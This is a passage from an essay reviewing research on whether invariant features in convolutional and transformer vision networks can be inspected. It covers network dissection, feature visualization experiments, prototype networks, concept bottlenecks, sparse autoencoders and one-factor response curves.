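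We should expect many images to share the same scores, because a typical input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and there are only 1,000 scores. More surprisingly, these images can look almost like natural photographs of different things. An image chosen only because it reproduces a network's scores for a photo of a jay might therefore not show a jay.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy error. Suppose either a crest or a blue back is enough to identify every jay in the training set. A network that uses only the crest can reach a very low error, so training does little to make it use the back as well. Its scores would then stay the same when the colour of the back changes, even though that colour is evidence about the species. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, while training the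 main network to make this impossible. This moves the information about the label into the scores.

Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a network to withstand all changes up to a certain size can make it ignore more of the changes that matter. These findings are compatible. If one short stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, a network that has learned to ignore every change of that size will also ignore the stroke, even if its metamers look more natural.

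### Tolerance without opacity

Tolerance alone doesn't make a feature hard to understand. Suppose a unit responds to an eye anywhere in the frame. Each picture that activates it shows an eye in one particular place, so no single picture reveals the unit's tolerance to position. But after seeing several pictures with the eye in different places, most people would conclude that the unit detects eyes. That description is no less abstract than the feature, because the word "eye" doesn't specify a position either.

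*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence from AlexNet. People looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and wrote a short description of the unit. Other people then judged whether each description was valid and voted on whether it fitted most of the patches.

| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid description | Average agreement with the description |
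|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59% | 82% |
| 2 | 49% | 76% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% |

The last layer did best on both measures, and most of its describable units responded to whole objects. People agreed less about what to call the first layer's filters, even though those are the easiest to display. If tolerance were the main obstacle to inspection and increased with depth, we would expect the last layer to do worse than the first. But depth is an imperfect measure of tolerance, because Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that object representations in convolutional networks became less tolerant in higher layers. The last layer also has an advantage because people have more names for objects than for textures.

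The people who made these judgements saw several patches for each unit, so the judgements don't refute the fourth premise. But they suggest that, when more pictures are available, the fact that no single picture is enough is a weak reason to think the features are hard to inspect.

### Features spread over many units

One rival explanation is that a feature may correspond to a combination of many units, so that inspecting them one at a time reveals little. Take two units, one for a crest and one for a dark throat band. A rotation by 45° replaces their activations c and b with

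(c − b)/√2 and (c + b)/√2.

A crest alone now gives (0.71, 0.71) and a throat band alone gives (−0.71, 0.71). Neither unit detects a single part any longer, but rotating the class vector in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the network classifies images exactly as before.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They compared the units' activations with images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each unit, they took the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and divided the area these shared with each concept by the area the two covered together. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 0.04. After a full rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts.

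The rotation barely reduced accuracy. In a separate run, the team retrained the layers above the rotated ones in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

This is strong evidence that tolerance is not the only reason features are hard to inspect. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, so the layer as a whole is exactly as tolerant as before, and its class and pose directions are just as well separated. Only the individual units become harder to interpret, and some may even become less tolerant. When the crest is visible, the crest unit outputs 1 whether or not the throat band is also visible, while the first rotated unit outputs 0.71 for the crest alone and 0 for both.

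The experiment also shows that AlexNet's own units match human concepts much better than random combinations of them do, so its features can't be spread evenly over all its units. However, the threshold of 0.04 is low, so many units may be only loosely related to the concept that best describes them. Units that match a concept missing from the list don't count.

According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers now suspect that networks store features "in superposition", as nearly perpendicular directions across many units. This lets a layer hold more features than it has units. For example, two units can hold three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first feature raises the first unit's activation and the other two lower it, so that unit doesn't represent any single feature. All three features could still be tolerant, or each could respond to just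 one pose.

Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of features. In biology, explanations in terms of cells and of organs can both be correct, and different ways of dividing a network into features might likewise suit different purposes. So even a perfect picture of one feature might depend on a division that other researchers would reasonably reject.

### Units that respond to several things

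A unit may also respond to more than one kind of object. In GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found one unit that responded to horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalizations, which seems fair, since horses and dogs have similar bodies and a jet can look like a long white ellipsoid. Their method labels each unit with only its best-matching concept, so it can't show how many units respond to unrelated things.

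A tolerant unit that adds evidence for a jay's front and back has the same form as a unit that adds evidence for jays and teapots, and feature visualization can produce a mixture for either. The difference is that people already regard a jay's front and back as belonging to one thing. If a unit tolerates only changes that people also disregard, a few pictures and a familiar word may describe it well. A unit is harder to understand when it groups images in a way that matches no human category.

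### Features people cannot perceive

Some features may be hard to inspect because people can't see them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses images that people and networks classify differently. In the best-known example, a network labeled a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after the image was changed in a way that people can't detect.

Buckner draws on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trained networks only on images altered in this way. These networks did well on new, natural images. When the team instead removed the fragile features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to mislead but less accurate. The features must therefore carry real information about the labels, even though people don't perceive them. Buckner adds that these features may be artefacts of how networks process images. A lens flare,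 for instance, is a product of the camera but still shows there is a bright light nearby.

People can at least partly detect some features of this kind. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in which people saw images designed to mislead networks and guessed which labels a network would choose. They did better than chance on most of the images.

These features pose a different problem from abstraction, because the network responds to too much detail rather than too little. Small changes can add up when a network sums over many pixels. If 150,528 pixel values each change by 0.01, and each change has the same sign as its weight of magnitude 0.1, the sum changes by about 150. A picture of such a feature might be accurate and still look meaningless to a person, but not because the feature tolerates changes in size or pose.

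### Representations that do not divide into parts

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether a network's parts stand for parts of the world at all. In a simple regression model of weight, one variable stands for height and another for age. In some models of fluids, by contrast, particles hop around a grid under simple rules. The model as a whole reproduces how fluids flow, but the individual grid points correspond to nothing in a real fluid. Duede argues that we have no good reason to think deep networks are more like the regression model than the fluid models.

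One example is a map that highlights the pixels most important for classifying a photograph as an eagle. Even if the map highlights the beak, the eyes and the edge of the white head, it does not establish that the network represents those parts, because other explanations fit the same map. Units that remain inactive may also matter as much as active ones.

Duede also criticizes Buckner's claim that networks build abstract concepts layer by layer from simpler ones. A layer transforms the previous layer's output, but this doesn't show that either layer represents part of a bird. In Duede's comparison, a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard, even if it preserves much of the information about the trees.

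In his most radical argument, he considers a network in which every unit helps to represent everything. Changing a single weight would change the whole representation, and only the complete network could be said to represent a jay. In such a network, a picture of one unit would be uninformative whether or not the network tolerated changes in pose.

The evidence suggests that convolutional networks are not distributed to that extent. A random rotation removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors, which should not have happened if every unit contributed equally to everything. InceptionV1's pathways for dogs' heads also have identifiable roles. And even if changing one weight affects every output slightly, it may affect the jay score a thousand times more than the sparrow score. Duede could fairly object that the overlap measurements only show a correlation between a unit and a concept, and answering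 him would require experiments that alter the unit. But he mainly argues that the evidence for meaningful parts is insufficient, which leaves open the possibility that such parts exist.

### Size and the cost of tolerance

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its weights resulted from the training data. To test a possible cause of opacity, he adds it to a small model that people understand, such as a short list of if-then rules, and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

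He applies the test to five properties of deep networks:

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Non-linear functions | No | No |
| Internal variables without a predefined meaning | No | No |
| Training on batches in a particular order | No | Yes |

A rule with a threshold is easy to follow even though it is non-linear, but a model with millions of simple rules is hard to follow because nobody can keep enough of them in mind. Søgaard also considers whether several properties together might cause inference-opacity. He says he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, but accepts that he hasn't proved size is the only cause.

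Søgaard doesn't test whether tolerance makes a model opaque, but we can. The rule "if any of these six pixels is brighter than 5, answer 'spot'" gives the same answer whichever of the six contains the spot, and anyone can understand it. By Søgaard's test, then, tolerance alone isn't enough for inference-opacity. Tolerance isn't enough for training-opacity either, since someone could write this rule by hand without training a network.

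Size doesn't fully explain why some units are harder to describe than others. The units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer all have the same number of incoming weights, yet people could describe 194 of them and not the other 62. Søgaard's account, however, is about whole networks. A person might understand every unit in a network and still be unable to follow how thousands of them produce an answer.

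Tolerance may contribute to opacity indirectly, by making the network larger. InceptionV1, for example, has mirrored pathways for dogs' heads and families of curve detectors. A network that needed a different detector for each combination of eight tilts, five sizes and two directions would need 80 detectors for a single crest. Each might be easy to picture, because it would respond to a crest at only one size and in one pose. Tolerance to position takes far fewer detectors, because convolution applies the same detector across the image.

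## How far inspection methods overcome the difficulty

One picture can't show how much variation a unit tolerates, so most methods for inspecting late layers use something richer, such as several pictures, a list of named attributes or a learned dictionary of features. To describe a tolerant feature, a method has to show what the feature responds to and which changes in the image barely affect it.

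### Several pictures instead of one

In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed multifaceted feature visualization for units that respond to several kinds of image. They first collected the training photographs that activated a unit most and sorted them into clusters of similar images. They then averaged a few images from each cluster and started a separate search from each average instead of from noise. For a unit that detected grocery stores, some searches produced shopfronts and others produced rows of fruit and vegetables.

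How the unit combines its evidence determines whether the separate searches end at different pictures. As before, F and B measure how strongly a picture shows a jay's front and back, with F² + B² = 1. One search starts from a mostly frontal picture, (F, B) = (0.95, 0.31), and another from a mostly rear view. If the unit takes the larger of F and B, the searches end at the pure front view, (1, 0), and the pure rear view, (0, 1), which shows that the unit responds to both. If the unit adds F and B, both searches move towards the same equal mix of front and back, (0.71, 0.71), and the views stay distinct only if the searches stop early.

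A simpler way to get several pictures is to search a large collection for the photographs that activate the unit most. These always show a possible bird in a possible pose, but they also show whatever tends to accompany the feature. If they all show blue jays, each probably includes both a crest and blue feathers, and we can't tell which matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear with dogs' faces. Supporters of synthetic images hoped that optimization would isolate the part that causes the response.

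### Predicting a unit's response

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with feature maps from InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

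With photographs as references, ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials. With synthetic images the figure was 82%, and without any references it was close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of references:

| References | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---:|---:|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

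This is direct evidence on the fourth premise. People learned something from one picture but much more from a larger set, at least when the set consisted of photographs. The weakly activating images may account for part of the gain, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it.

The new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task easier. If the references all show birds, a participant can choose a bird over a teapot without knowing whether the unit responds to birds in general, to blue feathers or to birds in profile.

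In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a larger scale and then made it harder. They tested 767 units from nine networks, including ResNet-50, the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. With photographs as references and extreme test images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved accuracy, and ConvNeXt's units were slightly harder to predict than those of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

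For two versions of ResNet-50, the team then took the test images from about the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. The 99th percentile is still a high activation, but about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would activate the unit more strongly. The references therefore show a small part of what the unit responds to. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the most extreme images activate a unit for a different reason from the others.

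These results, like the descriptions of AlexNet's units, suggest that features do not generally become harder to inspect with depth. Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial relationship between a layer's depth and people's accuracy for most of the networks, but later layers were easier to predict in the two networks trained on images paired with text.

Neither experiment directly tested what a unit ignores, but the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues came closer. They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90-by-90-pixel square in grey-brown or a similarly plain colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. To do this reliably, they needed to know which parts of the photograph could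 be covered without lowering the activation much.

Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, probably because they guessed that the main object matters more than its surroundings. Synthetic references raised this to 67%, and photographs did about as well. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch didn't help further. The two lead researchers also took the test, with similar results. Several reference images therefore gave people only a little information about which parts of an image a unit ignores. The experiment also didn't test changes such as a turned head or a smaller bird, which are different in kind from a covered patch.

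### What the strongest activation leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined whether a network processes feature visualizations the way it processes photographs. They made a visualization for each class score of Inception-V1 and recorded the activations it produced in every earlier layer. They then correlated these with the activations produced by photographs of the same class. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the correlation r to

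(r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different),

where r_same is the typical correlation between two photographs of one class, and r_different is that between photographs of two classes. Suppose two photographs of jays have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, and a jay and an airplane have 0.3. If the jay visualization and a photograph of a jay have a correlation of 0.32, the rescaled value is 0.1, so the visualization is hardly more like a jay than an airplane is.

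The rescaled values were close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. The network therefore processes the visualizations differently from photographs in most of its layers, even though they reach a high class score. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a jay would also differ from a photograph in its fine texture. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good visualization should at least resemble photographs in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. They tested only one network and one visualization method. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated patterns while its answers for photographs hardly change.

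If we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, we can guess the midpoint for any other image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove, in their most general result, that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if the unit could be any neural network.

Two units can reach their highest and lowest activations on the same images and still respond differently to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and one unit computes (x₁ + 5x₂)/6 while another computes (5x₁ + x₂)/6. Both units have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are fully bright, and their lowest, 0, when both are fully dark. For the image (1, 0), however, the first unit gives 0.17 and the second gives 0.83. Displaying the weights would distinguish these two units, but not two units in late layers.

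The proof concerns the worst case, but trained units are not arbitrary functions, and people predicted their responses better than chance. Still, the proof explains why a better optimizer would not be enough, because we cannot infer with certainty how a unit responds to the images in between, even from the perfect maximizing image. To learn what a unit tolerates, we need its responses to other images.

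### Matching parts to prototypes

Another approach is to build a network whose reasoning is easier to display. In 2019, Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced prototype networks in a paper called *This Looks Like That* and tested them on the CUB birds. A convolutional network first turns a photograph into a grid of activation lists, h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each position. Each species has several prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For a prototype p, the program finds the closest position in the grid,

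d² = minimum over i of ‖hᵢ − p‖²,

and converts the distance into a similarity,

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. The species score is a weighted sum of these similarities. If ε is 0.01, an exact match gives a similarity of log 100, or 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7.

During training, the program periodically replaces each prototype with the closest patch activations from a training photograph of the prototype's species, so it can display the prototype as that patch. An explanation might pair the crest in a new photograph with a crest from a training photograph and show how many points the match adds to the jay score. On cropped CUB photographs, Chen and colleagues reported accuracy within a few percentage points of the same networks without prototypes.

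The formula guarantees some tolerance to position, since the program takes the best match anywhere in the grid. The original problem remains for other factors, because a prototype is a picture of one patch, perhaps a crest in profile, and doesn't show whether the match depends on the crest's shape, its colour or the direction the bird is facing. People will probably assume that the network matches on whatever looks similar to them.

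How close two image patches are in activation space does not always match how alike they look to people. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that faint noise or JPEG compression artifacts could greatly change the similarity a prototype network computed between two patches, even though people saw little difference.

Meike Nauta and colleagues addressed this by changing an image's hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape and measuring how much its similarity to each prototype fell. If removing the blue from a bird's crest hardly affects the match, the prototype doesn't depend on that colour, even if its displayed patch is blue. The method therefore measures what a prototype ignores, which the displayed patch can't show. The same approach would work for pose if researchers had pictures of one bird from several angles.

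### Scores for named attributes

A description such as "has a crest" leaves size and pose open. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use such descriptions as an intermediate step. The network first computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of a list of attributes, and a second stage computes the species scores from these attribute scores alone. If the second stage is a weighted sum, a jay score might be

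s = 2.0 × crest + 1.5 × throat band − 2.0 × red feathers.

The attributes for the CUB bird images came from the dataset's annotations. Koh and his co-authors reported that training both stages together gave accuracy a few percentage points below that of an ordinary network. A person can correct an attribute score, for example by changing "crest" from 0.1 to 1, and see how the species scores change.

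The workers' attribute labels for individual CUB photographs were noisy, so the team gave every photograph of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. A jay seen from behind is therefore labelled as having a pale breast, even though the breast is hidden. To predict that label correctly, the network has to work out from the visible parts that the bird is probably a jay. If the attribute score is highly tolerant to pose, that is partly because it reflects a guess about the species instead of a view of the breast.

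Attribute scores can also carry information about more than the attribute they are named after, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021. Suppose the crest score is 0.9 for jays and 0.7 for cardinals. Both scores mean that a crest is probably present, but a second stage that receives the exact numbers can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation "it has a crest" would then be true but omit what decided the answer. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes this difference, though it may make the classifier less accurate.

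In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out that concept bottlenecks and prototype networks require retraining the model, so they can't explain an existing one. These methods' attribute scores also don't show where in the photograph the attribute is.

Labelling the units of an existing network avoids retraining, but the labels may hide which variations a unit fails to tolerate. When Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet's units with named concepts, they merged labels that differed only in position. The pixels of a cat's left front leg counted as "cat", "leg" and a colour such as "black". A unit that responded only to left legs could therefore receive the label "leg", so the label doesn't show that the unit tolerates changes in position.

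### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of names. It is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. It first computes a strength for every dictionary item,

z = max(0, Wx + b),

and then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is one item's direction in activation space, W and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training minimizes

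‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the items in use, weighted by λ.

The layer that stored three features in two units shows what the penalty does. The feature directions were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which add up to zero. An image containing only the second feature produces (−0.5, 0.87). The strengths (0, 1, 0) rebuild this exactly, but so do (1, 2, 1), because adding one unit of all three features changes nothing. The first solution has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so the penalty selects the first, which has a single active feature.

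The same penalty can merge features that occur together. Suppose the first two features usually appear in the same photographs. Together they produce (0.5, 0.87), at a total strength of 2. A new dictionary item pointing in that direction would rebuild the same vector at a strength of 1. If the dictionary has room, training can therefore favour an item for "crest with throat band" over separate items for the crest and the band. The learned items may not match the features the network uses.

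Stevens and colleagues trained such a dictionary, with 24,576 items, on a late layer of the vision transformer CLIP. They used it with a linear classifier that named 79.9% of CUB birds correctly. They interpreted an item by looking at the image patches that activated it most. To test the interpretation, they reduced the item's strength, rebuilt the activations and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. They added back the original reconstruction error so that the edit altered only the chosen item.

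They give four examples with birds:

| Original answer | Suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Dark necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed feature. This is stronger evidence than a set of pictures, because the researchers changed the feature and observed a sensible effect on the answer. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often suppressing a feature has the expected effect.

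A very abstract feature can still be easy to describe. Another of CLIP's features responded to crashed cars and planes, damaged metal, and cartoons of accidents. A small, varied set of these images suggests the word "accident" almost at once, though no single image could show the whole range. Stevens and colleagues found no single feature with this range in DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without text. To test whether the CLIP feature responded regardless of style, they chose images in different styles, which is a rough version of varying one factor deliberately.

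Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained to sort aircraft into 70 families, which it did with 92.2% accuracy on test images. The dictionary had 8,192 items and accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the last feature maps. Some items represented recognizable parts, including landing gear, cockpits, rows of windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

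The parts were less distinct than their names suggest. The landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and a feature for the housings under the wing flaps also responded to the fuselage. One reason is that the feature maps were only 7 by 7, so each position covered a large piece of the aircraft. The penalty may also contribute, because it favors combining things that occur together.

The names also suggest more tolerance than the features had. All 50 patches that most activated the landing-gear feature came from Boeing 737s, so it may respond less strongly to landing gear on other aircraft. A feature labelled from its strongest examples can look more or less abstract than it is, depending on which differences between the examples the labeller ignores.

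Sharma then tested whether eight hand-picked features affected the classifier's answers, using the 50 patches that activated each one most:

| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Answers changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block around the feature's patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block around a random patch | 1.07 | 4.5% |
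| Suppress the feature at every position | 0.10 | 0% |

Blurring shows that the features pointed to useful regions, although the comparison with random patches exaggerates the effect because a random patch is more likely to fall on sky or runway. Suppressing a feature never changed an answer, probably because several features and positions carry overlapping evidence, so removing one leaves enough for the classifier to recognize the aircraft. Sharma suggests suppressing related features as a group.

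This differs from the bird results, but the two tests measured different things. Stevens and colleagues showed cases in which suppression worked, and two similar bird species may differ mainly in one colour. Sharma averaged over photographs of aircraft that may differ in many parts. The networks also differed in architecture and training, so we can't conclude from the comparison that features in convolutional networks matter less.

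A dictionary may leave out information that the classifier needs. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the activations of two CLIP transformers with a dictionary's reconstructions and tested how well the models identified CUB bird species without training on labelled birds. Accuracy fell from 51.8% to about 48% for one model and from 55.1% to about 51.5% for the other. The dictionary learns to reproduce large variations in the activations, so it may miss a small difference between two sparrow species. Chatzoudis and colleagues similarly conclude that the features most important for reconstruction need not be the most useful for prediction.

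### Varying one factor at a time

The most direct way to find out what a feature ignores is to change one factor, keep everything else the same and record the response. To change a bird's position, size or rotation in the image plane, a program can cut out the bird, alter it and paste it back. Turning the bird to show its other side requires a 3D model or several photographs of the same bird. Plotting the feature's activation against the factor gives a response curve.

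Suppose we turn a jay and a sparrow from profile towards the camera and record two units:

| Turn | Unit A, jay | Unit A, sparrow | Unit B, jay | Unit B, sparrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 30° | 9 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 60° | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 90° | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A photograph of a jay in profile activates both units equally. The curves show that unit A tolerates the whole turn, while unit B tolerates about 30° and can't distinguish the species at 90°. This conclusion also requires the units' responses to the sparrow, because a unit that always gives 0 would have a flat curve too.

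Olah and colleagues used a version of this method to test curve detectors. Alcorn and colleagues used another with 3D objects, but recorded only whether the network's answer changed. Recording the activations of late units or dictionary features for the same images would show which of them stop responding before the answer changes.

Measurements spaced too widely can make a unit appear invariant to position when it is not. In the pooling example with the values 9 and 7, a shift of one place changed the average but a shift of four places did not, so measuring the response only at every fourth place would give a flat curve. Measuring at every pixel over a short range, and more coarsely over a long one, would avoid this error with little extra work.

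One-factor curves can also miss effects that appear only when factors change together. Suppose a unit gives 9 if a jay is either large or in profile, and 0 if it is neither. If we start with a large jay in profile and either shrink the bird or turn it, the response stays at 9. Both curves are flat, but the unit gives 0 for a small jay facing the camera. With four factors at ten values each, varying one factor at a time from a common starting point takes only 37 images, while testing every combination takes 10,000. Varying the factors two at a time takes 523 and would be enough to find this failure.

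Edited and rendered images may differ from real photographs. A pasted bird can have unnatural edges, and a 3D model may lack the fine structure of feathers, so a drop in the network's response could come from these flaws rather than from the change in pose. Researchers can check for this by pasting the bird back at its original size and position, which should leave the activation nearly unchanged, and by comparing some results with those from real photographs.

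Response curves cover only the factors that someone thought to vary. Metamers complement them because the search for images with matching activations can change anything in the picture, including properties that have no name. But curves for size, position and pose are enough to show how far a feature ignores those factors, and they don't require a picture of the feature.

A curve for one unit doesn't show how the network uses that unit. To find out, researchers could plot the jay score as the bird turns, then suppress one late feature and plot the score again. If the score fell only for rear views, the feature would supply the evidence for jays seen from behind, and the class score would be tolerant to the turn because several features each cover part of the range. If the score fell by the same amount at every angle, the feature itself would be tolerant to the turn.
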